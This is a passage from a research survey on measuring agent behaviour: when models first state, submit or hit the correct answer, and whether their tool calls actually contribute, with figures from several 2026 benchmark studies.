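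At each step, the model in this study says whether it wants to stop and how confident it is. The harness ends the run before the six-step limit if the model wants to stop and puts its confidence above 0.7, or if two tool calls in a row fail. The model has to give a final answer when the run ends, even if it ends at the limit. Given the same evidence, a model that states low confidence will search for longer than one that states high confidence. Some of the rise from 2.27 to 4.28 steps could therefore come from a change in how the model rates its own confidence. To check this, Peng and colleagues would need to take runs with similar evidence from before and after training and compare the confidence the model stated.

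## When the model first gives an answer

In the Lyon run, the model wrote "probably Lyon" at turn 3 and submitted "Lyon" at turn 5. Either turn could count as the time of its first answer. If tentative guesses count, a model that writes them out will seem to answer earlier than one that writes nothing between tool calls, even if both submit at the same turn.

The phrase "first answer" can refer to four different events.

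| Event | What it marks | In the Lyon run |
|---|---|---|
| First stated answer | The first candidate, right or wrong, in the model's visible text | Turn 3 |
| First submitted answer | The first answer sent through the channel that the harness treats as final | Turn 5 |
| Answer hit time | The first turn at which the correct answer appears, in retrieved evidence or in the model's own text | Turn 4 in evidence, turn 3 in the model's text |
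| Forced answer | The answer the model gives if someone stops it at a chosen point and makes it answer | Unknown without more runs |

These hit times are right only if Lyon is the correct answer and the page opened at turn 4 is the first result to name it. If the correct answer were Grenoble, the model would still have stated an answer at turn 3 and submitted one at turn 5, but the correct answer would never have appeared in its text. Measuring hit time therefore requires an answer key, which isn't needed to time a stated or submitted answer.

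A finished log is enough to find all of these except a forced answer, which requires running the model again. If a run reaches its limit without submitting an answer, its submission time is censored at that limit.

### Finding the first stated answer

No particular tool call marks a stated answer, so a person or a language model has to read the transcript to find one. *Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used language models to do this for conversations about images. The judge model lists every turn in which the tested model proposes an answer, and marks each answer right or wrong. A hedged remark such as "it might be a computer mouse" counts as an attempt, but a request for more information doesn't. Repeating an answer in a later turn counts as a new attempt.

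The list gives the turn of the first attempt, the turn of the first correct attempt, and whether the last turn still contains the correct answer. If a model answers correctly at turn 2 but wrongly at the end, the list shows that it found the answer and then lost it, whereas ordinary accuracy would count only a failure.

If the judge misses an early wrong attempt, the model seems to have waited longer to answer than it did, and the judge's instructions describe this as the most damaging mistake it can make. The judge may also mistake a list of places to check for an answer. Teja and colleagues used two sets of instructions. Given a remark like "Lyon or Geneva", the judge records both cities under one set, but only the candidate the model settles on in that turn under the other.

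The majority verdict of eleven judge models matched the human verdict in 96.0 percent of 400 conversations. But the people judged only whether the final answer was right, so this figure doesn't measure how often a judge model is wrong about where the first attempt occurs.

Models are also harder to compare because some providers show their models' reasoning and others don't, so the same early guess may appear in one log and be missing from another. Excluding all reasoning text makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes the recorded first answer later whenever a model had already given one in its reasoning.

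### Answers outside the submission channel

A submission should be easier to time because the harness logs it, but in *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), one model often bypassed the submission tool. The text-only benchmark has 2,620 dialogues in which a simulated user makes a request and then two follow-ups. The model can call `finish` to give its final answer to a request, or `message_user` to ask the user something. The user makes the next request only after the model calls `finish`.

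GPT-OSS-120B wrote an answer as plain text instead of calling `finish` in 56.1 percent of its dialogues. Each of the other eight models did so in at most 0.5 percent of its dialogues. The harness treats plain text as a message to the user, so the simulated user replies and the request stays open.

In one dialogue, the user asked when a basketball game would start, and GPT-OSS gave a time in plain text. The user then asked about fan events, merchandise and food. The judge scores the last answer before the request closes, so it compared an answer about food with the question about the starting time. In cases like this, the submission log also does not contain the first answer.

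The 56.1 percent covers only text that contains a `final_answer` field, meaning the model wrote out a submission in the wrong place. It doesn't cover answers in ordinary sentences. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 0.3 percent, although some of its `message_user` calls contained answers rather than questions.

A model can also call `finish` to give up. GPT-OSS did this in 12.4 percent of its `finish` calls, GPT-5.4-mini in 6.9 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 0.1 percent. If we counted every first `finish` call as an answer, a model that gave up quickly would appear to answer early.

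GPT-OSS succeeded on 65.2 percent of initial requests and 49.0 percent of second follow-ups, the largest drop of the nine models. Gholami and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the misplaced answers. In Zhou and colleagues' harness, where the final answer is plain text, the same behavior would simply end the run. A late or missing submission can therefore come from a mismatch between model and harness. Comparing the submission log with the stated answers can reveal such a mismatch.

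### When the correct answer first appears

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, measured answer hit time in text-only web search. They search the log for the correct answer or a known variant of its name, and record the first round in which it appears in retrieved text and the first in which it appears in the model's text. The hit time is the earlier of the two:

T_hit = min(T_tool, T_model)

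A round is a turn, and anything before the first retrieval counts as round 0. If the answer never appears in one of the two places, the time for that place is infinite.

They also flag every run in which the model names the correct answer before any retrieved text contains it. In one example, a question describes a Roman conqueror, a naval battle and a legendary queen, and asks for the queen's name. The model proposed Cleopatra before its first search, then put her name in a query. The pages it retrieved only confirmed the answer it already had.

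Three annotators checked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged runs without knowing which were which. They confirmed that the model had named the answer first in 89 percent of the flagged runs and 3 percent of the others. On the complete set of questions in one experiment, the test flagged 12.7 percent of successful runs. If the same error rates apply there, the true share is:

0.127 × 0.89 + 0.873 × 0.03 = 0.139

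The false alarms and the misses nearly cancel, so the overall rate is more reliable than the flag on any single run.

Text matching has other weaknesses. A short answer, such as a year or a colour, can match by chance, and the correct name may appear in a list of fifty with nothing to single it out. Deng and colleagues therefore treat hit time as a measure of when the answer first appeared, which may be well before the model had enough evidence to be sure of it.

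The method would fail more seriously with images. Suppose a crop shows the word "Lyon" on a bus stop, and the model reads it and writes it down as the answer. The log contains no text to match, so the test flags the run as naming the answer before the evidence appeared, even though the model got it from the crop. To use the test on multimodal runs, someone would have to label which images and crops show the answer.

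Hit times can differ greatly between sets of questions that take the same number of calls. The table shows averages for one model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on 200 questions from each of five sets. Every figure except accuracy covers successful runs only.

| Question set | Hit time in rounds | Retrieval calls | Named before evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek | 5.7 | 20.6 | 2.1% | 97.5% |
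| DeepDive | 15.5 | 47.7 | 7.4% | 94.0% |
| DeepResearch-9K | 3.4 | 47.8 | 27.3% | 49.5% |
| OpenSeeker | 9.3 | 84.7 | 31.9% | 67.5% |
| FORT | 46.9 | 141.0 | 10.7% | 60.5% |

The model made about 48 tool calls per question on both DeepDive and DeepResearch-9K. The correct answer first appeared after about 15 rounds on DeepDive and about three on DeepResearch-9K, so much of the work on DeepResearch-9K probably came after the answer had appeared. We can't calculate how much by subtracting rounds from calls, because a round can contain several calls.

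The hit time also depends on the model. On the same OpenSeeker questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 50.2 calls and a hit time of 2.5 rounds, compared with 84.7 calls and 9.3 rounds for Qwen. The two hit times may cover different subsets of these questions, because each average includes only the runs that model got right. Comparing only the tasks both models solved would remove this problem. Batching can also distort the comparison, since a model that sends five searches per round sees more results by round 3 than one that sends a single search.

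The wording of the question also affects hit time. Deng and colleagues made their questions harder to search for by replacing exact details with vaguer ones, such as "the second half of the nineteenth century" for 1863. Without this step, the average hit time fell from 16.1 to 9.3 rounds, and the number of calls fell from 92.3 to 72.7. A low hit time may therefore mean only that the question contained a good search term.

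### Making the model answer early

A model may settle on an answer long before it writes one down. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, tried to detect this in text-only reasoning by Qwen3 models. They let the model reason in full, then cut its reasoning after each sentence in turn. At each cut they added the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, and let the model complete it. The result is a sequence of forced answers:

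A₀, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ

A₀ is the answer without any reasoning, and Aₙ is the answer after all the reasoning. The tasks were to answer multiple-choice questions, answer questions with numeric answers, write a search query and choose a tool.

Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed on only 32 percent of questions. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. When choosing a tool, the models hardly ever changed their answer while reasoning. Datta and colleagues found that simple rules for stopping early saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 2 percent.

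A forced answer can change by chance because the models sample their words with some randomness. On multiple-choice and numeric questions, each line of reasoning had about three brief flips, in which the answer changed and soon changed back. Datta and colleagues filter these out by accepting a new answer only if it holds for several sentences in a row.

In an invented example, the answers at successive sentences are Lyon, Paris, Lyon, Lyon, Geneva, Geneva, Geneva. The raw sequence has three changes. If a new answer must hold for two sentences, Paris disappears and only the change to Geneva remains. The filter registers that change one sentence late, at the second Geneva.

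The results show what the model answers when someone stops it partway through its reasoning. This doesn't establish what the study's title suggests, that the later reasoning only explains a decision the model has already made. The answer may stay the same because the model checked it and found nothing wrong, or an early guess may match the final answer by chance.

The same method could work on an agent's run. After each turn, researchers would take away the tools and ask for the best answer so far, repeating the request several times to average out random variation. In the Lyon run, the model might already answer "Lyon" after the two crops at turn 1, two turns before it wrote the city's name. A model with practice at answering under pressure, such as AdaTurn, would probably do better on this test even if it hadn't settled on its answer earlier.

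### Early answers in conversations about images

Teja and colleagues measured how accuracy varies with when a model first attempts an answer. They wrote 300 questions about 93 scenes and split each scene into layers, one for the background and one for each object. In some conversations only the question arrives piece by piece, in others only the layers do, and in the rest both do. The models call no tools. A simulated user sends them the pieces, and each reply must be either an answer or one clarifying question.

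The table groups conversations by when the model first attempted an answer, and gives the share that ended with a correct one.

| First attempt, as a share of the conversation | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eleven open models | 38.8% | 45.8% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 18.8% | 45.7% | 50.4% | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 58.7% | 62.2% | 65.5% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
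| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 86.5% | 82.9% | 82.8% | 83.7% | 85.7% |

The open models did worst when they answered in the first fifth of the conversation, but they also did badly when they waited until the last fifth. About 62 percent of their first attempts came in the first two fifths. Timing made little difference for Gemini, so an early attempt was a bad sign for Qwen2.5-VL-32B but not for every model.

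Teja and colleagues contrast their result with *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, a text-only study by Laban and colleagues in which accuracy kept rising the longer a model waited to answer. They attribute the rise to the information each new message adds in a text conversation, which makes a later answer better informed. But when a scene is split into pieces, a model that still hasn't answered near the end often couldn't put them together.

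The models chose when to answer, so these figures don't show that waiting improves an answer. A confusing question could make a model answer both late and incorrectly. Forcing every model to answer at a fixed turn would separate the effect of waiting from the effect of the question.

The instructions also encourage early attempts by telling the model to answer as soon as the information allows and to keep answering on each later turn. An agent with tools can also make another call without giving an answer, and that alone would probably delay its first stated answer.

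Teja and colleagues found that about 30% to 40% of correct answers came before the model had seen the layer that supported them, depending on which conversations were counted.

### Very short runs

A run may end after one or two searches because the question was easy or because the model already knew the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) helps separate these explanations for text-only web search. Its 335 questions resemble BrowseComp's, but each depends on a little-known fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built, such as a newly disclosed software flaw. Without tools, every model tested answered fewer than 2 percent of them correctly, compared with 20 to 44 percent on a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents.

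On BrowseComp, a distinct cluster of runs finishes within very few turns. On LiveBrowseComp, that cluster largely disappears, and most runs center on a single, higher number of turns.

Harder questions could have had the same effect, but people found the two benchmarks about equally hard. They solved 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions and 31 percent of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. Guessing probably doesn't explain most of the cluster either, since a model can guess about a recent event as well as about an old one. Memory is the best explanation, although recent and obscure pages may also be harder to find with the models' search tool than with the search engines people used. Because the comparison is between the shapes of two distributions, we can't use it to work out what share of the short BrowseComp runs relied on memory.

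The researchers also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries on the fixed-collection version of BrowseComp used information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. These figures don't distinguish queries based on a remembered answer from queries that test a reasonable hypothesis.

### After the first answer

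Once a model has stated an answer, it can check or revise that answer, or repeat earlier work. In the Lyon run, the model wrote "probably Lyon" and then opened a page that could have shown that the shop was in another city, so turn 4 looks like a check. If the page had pointed to Grenoble and the model had changed its answer, that would have been a revision. Sending the same search again would have been repetition. Each would delay the submission by a turn.

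Teja and colleagues tracked how models revised their stated answers by scoring each successive attempt in conversations where the question arrived in pieces. Accuracy rose from 34 percent on the first attempt to 51 percent on the sixth, then fell to 26 percent on the tenth. They describe models still revising after six attempts as drifting away from an answer. The fall may partly reflect which conversations last that long, because models that answer correctly early on may make fewer further attempts, leaving more confusing questions among the later ones.

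Searching can also lead a model away from an answer it would otherwise have given. In another *LiveBrowseComp* experiment, the researchers left the search tool working but removed every document that supported the correct answer. Without tools, the six models had answered an average of 26.1 percent of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. When they searched without those documents, the average was 6.2 percent. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5 to 8.0 percent.

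A model could have dropped a correct answer because it found no support for it, or followed a misleading document to a wrong one. It might also never have thought of the correct answer once it started searching. The score is the same in each case, but the answers stated in the transcripts would differ.

Checking and repetition are harder to tell apart, because the answer stays the same in both. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) examined what long runs gain from continued searching. They ran six agents on 830 text-only questions for which people had marked the relevant documents, including *key documents* that are enough to give the answer. They divided each run into steps of one search and any pages opened before the next search.

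Agents usually found a key document early or not at all. After five steps, the share of runs in which the agent had found one ranged from 28.8 percent for Tongyi DeepResearch to 51.9 percent for GLM 5.1. After 25 steps, every agent was 4 to 10 percentage points below its final share, which ranged from 59.6 to 86.0 percent.

Incorrect runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones. Most of the extra length came after the last new evidence, which arrived no more than about seven steps later than in correct runs. Between 48 and 64 percent of incorrect runs never found a key document. In those runs, the agents kept searching because they lacked the evidence to answer. Stopping them earlier would save calls but wouldn't correct the answers.

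After an agent had found a key document, 58 to 74 percent of its steps brought no new evidence. Some of these steps may have been sensible checks, as when an agent searches for a date it has already seen and gets the same page back. GPT-OSS-120B sent a nearly identical query on only 5.0 percent of its moves, and the other agents did so on 1.5 percent or fewer.

Liu, Mao and colleagues tracked documents rather than stated answers, so their results don't show when an agent first proposed its final answer. Recording both would be more useful. For example, Kimi K2.6 had found a key document in 52.0 percent of the questions it failed. In such a run, the correct answer may appear early in the evidence but never in the model's text. The run's combined hit time would be low, as it would be if the model had found the answer quickly and spent the rest of the run checking it.

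### Explaining an early or a late answer

A model may answer early because it recognises the answer in the image, remembers it from training, or guesses, or because the task is easy. These explanations can overlap. For example, a model might recognise a cathedral in a photograph and then remember which city it is in. Still, any two of these explanations lead to different predictions.

| Early answer | An observation that would separate the two |
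|---|---|
| Recognition or memory | Hide the detail that gives the answer away. A recognised answer should disappear and a remembered one should remain. |
| Recognition or guessing | Edit the detail so that another answer is correct. A recognised answer should change to match, and a guess would do so only by chance. |
| Recognition or an easy task | Give weaker models the same task. If it is easy, they should also answer early and correctly. |
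| Memory or guessing | Ask repeatedly without the image or tools. A remembered answer should keep recurring and be right, while guesses should vary. |
| Memory or an easy task | Write similar questions about facts newer than the model's training. Early answers should become rare if they came from memory. |
| Guessing or an easy task | Score the early answers. Guesses should be right about as often as chance allows, and answers to easy tasks much more often. |

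In *ToolTurns*, GPT-5.4-mini handled 28.3 percent of its initial requests without calling any of the information tools, and succeeded on 44.3 percent of those. Its success rate on all initial requests was 57.6 percent, which implies about 63 percent on the requests where it did use the tools. This suggests that it didn't skip them mainly on easy requests, since we would then expect a higher success rate without them. But the requests without calls may include some it gave up on, so we can't attribute the low score entirely to bad guesses.

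A late answer may reflect care, a difficult task or poor search.

| Late answer | An observation that would separate the two |
|---|---|
| Care or difficulty | Force an answer after every turn. A careful model should be right well before it submits, while on a difficult task the forced answers should stay wrong until late. |
| Care or poor search | Find out when the key evidence arrives. A careful model should have it early and then test its answer, while poor search should find it late or never. |
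| Difficulty or poor search | Give other models the same task and tools. If the task is difficult, they should also need a long time. |

Forced answers can make habitual extra calls look like careful checking. A model that always makes five more calls after reaching the right answer would pass the test, even if none of those calls could have changed its answer. Reading the later queries helps distinguish habit from checking. In the Lyon run, a search for other branches of the same shop could have overturned the answer, but a second search for "Lyon" and the shop's name could hardly have changed it.

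In the data from Liu, Mao and colleagues, all six agents answered the same questions with the same search engine, which lets us compare difficulty and poor search as explanations for failure. On 366 questions, some agents found a key document and others didn't. Those that found one answered correctly 73.8 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent for those that didn't. Agents could therefore answer these questions with the available tools, and many of the failures came from their queries.

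When agents disagreed on the same question, the correct ones made 14 fewer searches on average. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the reverse for coding agents, whose successful runs on a given problem were slightly longer than failed ones. This may be because a coding agent can keep testing and improving a solution after finding the fault, whereas a search agent has little left to do once it has found and checked a fact.

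## Whether the calls contributed to the answer

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked what a glove in a photograph of street food is made of. The agent writes and runs a short Python program before answering, but the program only reloads the photograph and displays it again, without enlarging or otherwise changing it. A model with no tools answers correctly at the first attempt.

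This call looks fine in the log. It ran without an error and didn't repeat an earlier call, so in every statistic from the previous sections it would count the same as a crop that made an unreadable label readable. To know whether the call helped, we would have to know what the model would have answered without it, or if the call had returned something else, and we can't learn that from the log of a single run.

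Researchers have tried to determine whether tool calls contributed to an answer by checking the calls against the facts a task requires, running the same model without tools, and changing what a tool returns. Only the last method directly tests whether the tool's result affected the answer.

### Credit against a reference

For each of the 191 tasks in TAE-Bench, Liu and colleagues built an *evidence graph*. Each node is a statement that can matter to the solution, such as a fact in the materials, a rule or an intermediate result, and has a check that a program can run on the log. An arrow between two nodes means one supports the other. In an expense audit, for example, the receipt for expense claim C04 and the policy's rule on alcohol both support the node that classifies C04 as alcohol. The check on the receipt accepts either its text or a view of the original image, so a model can use different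 tools to pass it. The average graph has 62 nodes and 135 arrows.

The scorer goes through a run in order and gives each call one of four labels.

| Label | What it means |
|---|---|
| Error | The call failed |
| Repeat | The call matches an earlier successful call in the run |
| Effective | The call was the first to satisfy some node's check, or it prepared for a call that did |
| Redundant | The call ran and was new, but earned no credit |

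Writing a script counts as preparation if a later call runs the script and obtains a required fact. A script that the model never uses earns nothing. The effective interaction rate of a run is then:

effective interaction rate = effective calls / all calls

A model's overall rate is the average over its successful runs. On one task that GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both solved, Sol made 3 calls and DeepSeek made 15. Two of each model's calls were effective, so the rate was 67 percent for Sol and 13 percent for DeepSeek.

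Suppose the graph for the Lyon task had only two nodes, the shop's name and its city. The first crop shows the name and the page gives the city, so both calls are effective. The failed text recognition is an error, and the second crop and the image search are redundant. The text search supplied the page's address, but the preparatory links that Liu and colleagues describe run through files and folders, so supplying the address would probably not make the search effective. If the search results had already included the city, the search would be effective and the page visit redundant. The rate is 2/6, or 33 percent, in both cases, although the model could hardly have found the page without searching.

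Checking an answer earns no credit either. A model that reads a blurred receipt without a tool and then confirms the total with text recognition has a lower rate than one that answers from its first reading. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a graph can leave out useful exploration.

The rate still distinguishes models with equal accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solve the same share of strategic tasks, but their rates on those tasks are 54.6 and 22.3 percent. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which are also tied, have rates of 52.4 and 33.9 percent. However, a better model doesn't always have a higher rate. Kimi-K3.1-Pro solves more tasks than Kimi-K3 and uses fewer calls on the tasks both solve, but its rate on those tasks is 2.6 points lower.

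The labels can miss a lot, as one geometry task shows. The two Kimi models had to identify a mesh from a picture. Kimi-K3 failed after 64 calls, 5 of which were labelled effective. Kimi-K3.1-Pro succeeded after 35 calls, 8 of which were labelled effective, so even in the successful run more than three quarters of the calls were not.

The models differed mainly in how they tested their ideas. K3.1-Pro built each candidate mesh, projected it back onto the picture and measured how far its points lay from the observed ones. The median distance was 2.0 pixels for the right candidate and about 13 for the other two. K3 submitted a candidate that implied 2,002 shortest routes, despite having found evidence against it, a path across the visible faces with only one shortest route. An "effective" label means that the evidence appeared in the run. Liu and colleagues state that the label doesn't establish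 that the model understood or used that evidence.

We also don't know how often the labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues describe an audit in which two people would label complete runs without seeing the automatic labels. The scorer would pass if it missed at most 10 percent of the calls that people judged useful. They report no results from this audit, so small differences in the rate deserve little weight.

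Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-MME*, compare runs with human ones instead. All of their 418 tasks require the model to transform an image, and many also require a web search. Their overthinking score measures how far the model exceeds a minimal human solution, where C is the number of interactions:

overthinking = max(0, C_model − C_human) / (C_human + 1)

If the human solution takes 3 interactions and the model takes 11, the score is 8/4 = 2. A model that takes 2 interactions gets a zero, the best possible score, but so does a model that guesses without making a call. The score is therefore useful only alongside accuracy and the benchmark's checkpoints.

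For visual steps, one type of checkpoint records whether the model started the required tool at the right point, and another records whether the resulting image contains the evidence. For the second type, a judge inspects the crop using a question such as "What is the road name shown in the image?" A crop of the wrong road sign would pass the first check and fail the second. These checks are more informative than a call count, although a model can produce the right crop and then not use it.

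The human minimum may also go out of date. When writing the questions, annotators looked for details that a strong model such as Gemini 3 Pro missed in the whole image but could read after processing. A newer model might read them without tools.

### Runs with and without tools

Zhou and colleagues tested each model on the same questions with and without their harness. All five models in their log analysis were more accurate with the harness, but each also got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without tools.

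| Model | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with tools | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.0% | 60.1% | 4,649 | 1,967 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 53.7% | 62.2% | 4,381 | 2,146 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 57.9% | 67.7% | 4,191 | 1,382 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64.3% | 72.7% | 3,153 | 1,025 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.7% | 77.0% | 2,336 | 700 |

(These figures weight every question equally, so they differ from the averages over benchmarks given earlier.)

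For every ten wrong answers that the harness corrected, it made three to five correct answers wrong. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because two runs of the same model without tools would also disagree on some questions. The models made between 12 (Luna) and 28 (Qwen3-VL-32B) calls for each net correction. This is a fair measure of efficiency, but it doesn't mean that 11 of Luna's 12 calls were useless, since some were on questions that Luna answered correctly with or without tools.

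The longer prompt probably doesn't explain the gains, because the models' accuracy hardly changed when they had tools but didn't call them. This supports Zhou and colleagues' view that the gains come from using the tools.

It is harder to say which tools were responsible. For each tool, the table shows how much Astra gained on the questions where it used that tool. It also gives a control, which Zhou and colleagues describe as the gain on the questions where Astra did not use the tool.

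| Tool | Share of questions | Gain where used | Reported control | Gain on all other questions, from the totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page visit | 3% | +33.4 | +10.3 | +5.5 |
| Image search | 7% | +26.1 | +5.1 | +4.6 |
| Text search | 7% | +19.5 | +8.3 | +5.3 |
| Zoom | 23% | +9.4 | +5.2 | +5.3 |
| Camera movement | 8% | +8.4 | +3.6 | +6.0 |
| Code | 4% | +7.0 | +8.3 | +6.2 |
| Text recognition | 5% | +4.8 | +10.7 | +6.3 |
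| Object grounding | 65% | +4.3 | +5.1 | +9.9 |
| Depth | 8% | +3.5 | +4.6 | +6.5 |

We include the last column because the reported controls are inconsistent with the overall gains. The clearest case is Qwen3-VL-8B, which gained 14.3 points on the 54 percent of questions where it used object grounding and, according to the control, lost 20.1 on the others. That would be an overall loss of about 1.6 points, but the model gained 10.1. The controls may cover only some of the other questions. The three web tools stand out whichever comparison we use, but text recognition and depth do not.

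These differences are correlations, as Zhou and colleagues point out, because the model chooses when to use each tool. Astra tends to visit web pages on questions that it can't answer from the image. It got only 28.9 percent of those right without tools, so it had more room to improve. A run that uses three tools also counts towards the gain of all three, so a page visit may get credit for an answer that was already in the search results.

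Removing one tool from every run avoids some of this, because the model no longer decides which questions go without it. Wu, Gao and Yang (2026) did this with reverse image search in *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search*, giving four models 200 tasks from MMSearch-Plus and at most ten tool calls per run. Among runs that reached an answer, having the tool raised accuracy by 14 to 19 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but by only 5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which often recognised the picture without it. Different runs may have reached an answer in each setting, but most of these gains are too large for that to be a likely explanation.

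### Questions the model could already answer

Guo and colleagues asked whether tools let an agent solve questions that it could not solve without them. They studied DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that write code to crop images or do calculations. The questions covered photographs, text recognition, charts and mathematics. They ran both agents normally and again with a prompt that forbade code. They also trained a separate model on data from the same pool as DeepEyesV2's, after another model had rewritten the tool steps as ordinary reasoning. They call this model a "pure-text reasoner", although it sees the images.

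Few of the questions that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools required them, since 93.2 percent were also solved in at least one of the two tool-free settings. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0 percent.

These percentages probably make the tools look less useful than they were, because a question counts as solvable without tools if either of two attempts succeeds. Guo and colleagues also compare each agent with just its own tool-free version on the questions where the agent called a tool.

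| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Corrected by tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Spoiled by tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

DeepEyesV2 got 61.6 percent of these questions right with tools, and it got about 15 percent of that group wrong without them. That is more than twice the 6.8 percent left by the first comparison. But using tools also made as many right answers wrong as it corrected, so overall accuracy did not improve.

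In Zhou and colleagues' harness, corrected answers outnumbered spoiled ones by at least two to one. The choice of tools may explain much of this. Web search supplies facts that are not in the image, and a dedicated detector may find objects that the model misses, whereas a crop shows the model part of a picture it has already seen.

Thyme's 96.0 percent is less informative than it seems, because Thyme seldom uses its tools. The figure covers every question Thyme solved with tools available, and Thyme probably made no call on most of them. For photographs, Guo and colleagues had 2,195 DeepEyesV2 runs with tool calls to examine, but only 255 from Thyme. For charts, they had 16 from Thyme.

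Guo and colleagues had a language model classify what the tool calls did in the runs that contained them, and checked 40 percent of its labels by hand. In DeepEyesV2's runs on text recognition, 63.6 percent of the calls only confirmed what the model had already concluded. On photographs, 63.7 percent of the calls failed or contributed nothing. Among the questions where the classifier found that a tool had supplied new, correct information that DeepEyesV2 used, the model could still solve 59.7 percent without tools.

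The classifier could still be right despite this last result. A model may read a price from an enlarged crop even when it could have read it in the full image. In that case the crop contributed to the answer without being necessary for it, and runs without tools test only whether the crop was necessary.

Comparing a model's accuracy with and without tools may not reliably show whether the tools help, since two studies got opposite results for Thyme. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that tools raised Thyme's accuracy on HR-Bench 4K, a test with very large photographs, from 74.7 to 78.3 percent. Guo and colleagues found that tools lowered it from 78.5 to 77.0 percent. The studies differ mainly in Thyme's accuracy without tools, and the same is true on two other benchmarks. A likely reason is that each study used a different prompt to switch the tools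 off, and an agent trained to write code may cope better with one wording than another. If so, tools appear more helpful than they are partly because an unfamiliar prompt lowers accuracy without them.

### Changing what the tool returns

If a model uses a tool's result, changing that result should be able to change the answer. Guo and colleagues tested this by editing finished runs and having the model answer again. In one version they kept each call but emptied its result, and in the other they deleted the call but kept the result.

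Emptying the results lowered DeepEyesV2's accuracy on ChartQA only slightly, from 88.1 to 87.1 percent. On MathVerse, a set of mathematical problems with diagrams, accuracy fell from 52.2 to 48.0 percent, so some results mattered there. Deleting the calls lowered accuracy more, to 80.2 percent on ChartQA and 40.2 percent on MathVerse. Guo and colleagues conclude that DeepEyesV2 depends more on the form of the call than on what it returns. But the call includes the program, and a program that sets up a calculation already contains much of the solution, so deleting the call probably removes reasoning as well as form.

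Wang and colleagues describe more precisely what such experiments measure. In their causal graph, an image and a question can lead to an answer in three ways. The model can answer directly, it can make a call whose result informs the answer, or the call itself can influence the answer regardless of what it returns, for example by making the model more confident in a guess.

The part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step is called the *indirect effect*. For a cause with two settings, x and x′, and an intermediate step M, it is:

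indirect effect = E[Y(x, M(x′))] − E[Y(x, M(x))]

Here Y is the outcome, M(x′) is the value the intermediate step would take under x′, and E is the average. We hold the cause fixed and change only the intermediate step. For a crop, we keep the model's request and change the picture that comes back.

Wang and colleagues did this by replacing every crop with one of the same shape from elsewhere in the same image. The table shows the accuracy of six models on V*, a test of small details in photographs.

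| Model | No tools | Real crops | Wrong crops | Runs that hit the call limit with wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

DeepEyes, the predecessor of DeepEyesV2, was just as accurate with wrong crops as with right ones, and wrong crops lowered Thyme's accuracy only slightly. On another benchmark, MME-RealWorld-Lite, having tools raised Thyme's accuracy by 6.3 points, and replacing the crops didn't lower it. Thyme's gain there can't have come from what the tool returned, which fits both its rare use of tools and the problem with tool-free prompts.

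At the other extreme, Mini-o3 lost 64 points. The crops can't have been worth that much, because it still scores 82.3 percent without tools. Mini-o3 and the two Qwen models often detected that the picture didn't match their request and kept calling the tool until they ran out of calls. When Wang and colleagues made the models answer at the limit, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below its normal level. A large drop therefore shows that a model responds to its crops, but it doesn't measure how much they help.

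To measure that, Wang and colleagues changed one crop at a time and read the model's preference immediately afterwards. The questions were multiple-choice. They forced an answer at that point and compared the probabilities of the option letters. The model's *lead* is the probability of the right option minus that of the strongest wrong one:

g = P(right option) − P(strongest wrong option)

They call the effect of the crop's content its *visual evidence gain*. It is the change in the lead after the real crop minus the change after a wrong one. The lead before the call cancels out:

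(g_real − g_before) − (g_wrong − g_before) = g_real − g_wrong

If the lead is 0.2 before the call, 0.8 after the real crop and 0.3 after a wrong one, the gain is 0.5, the difference between the real and wrong crops. The other 0.1 of the 0.6 improvement came from making the call at all. Wang and colleagues report these averages for three models on V*.

| Model | Change in lead, real crop | Change in lead, wrong crop | Visual evidence gain | Calls with a gain near zero |
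|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 81% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 56% |

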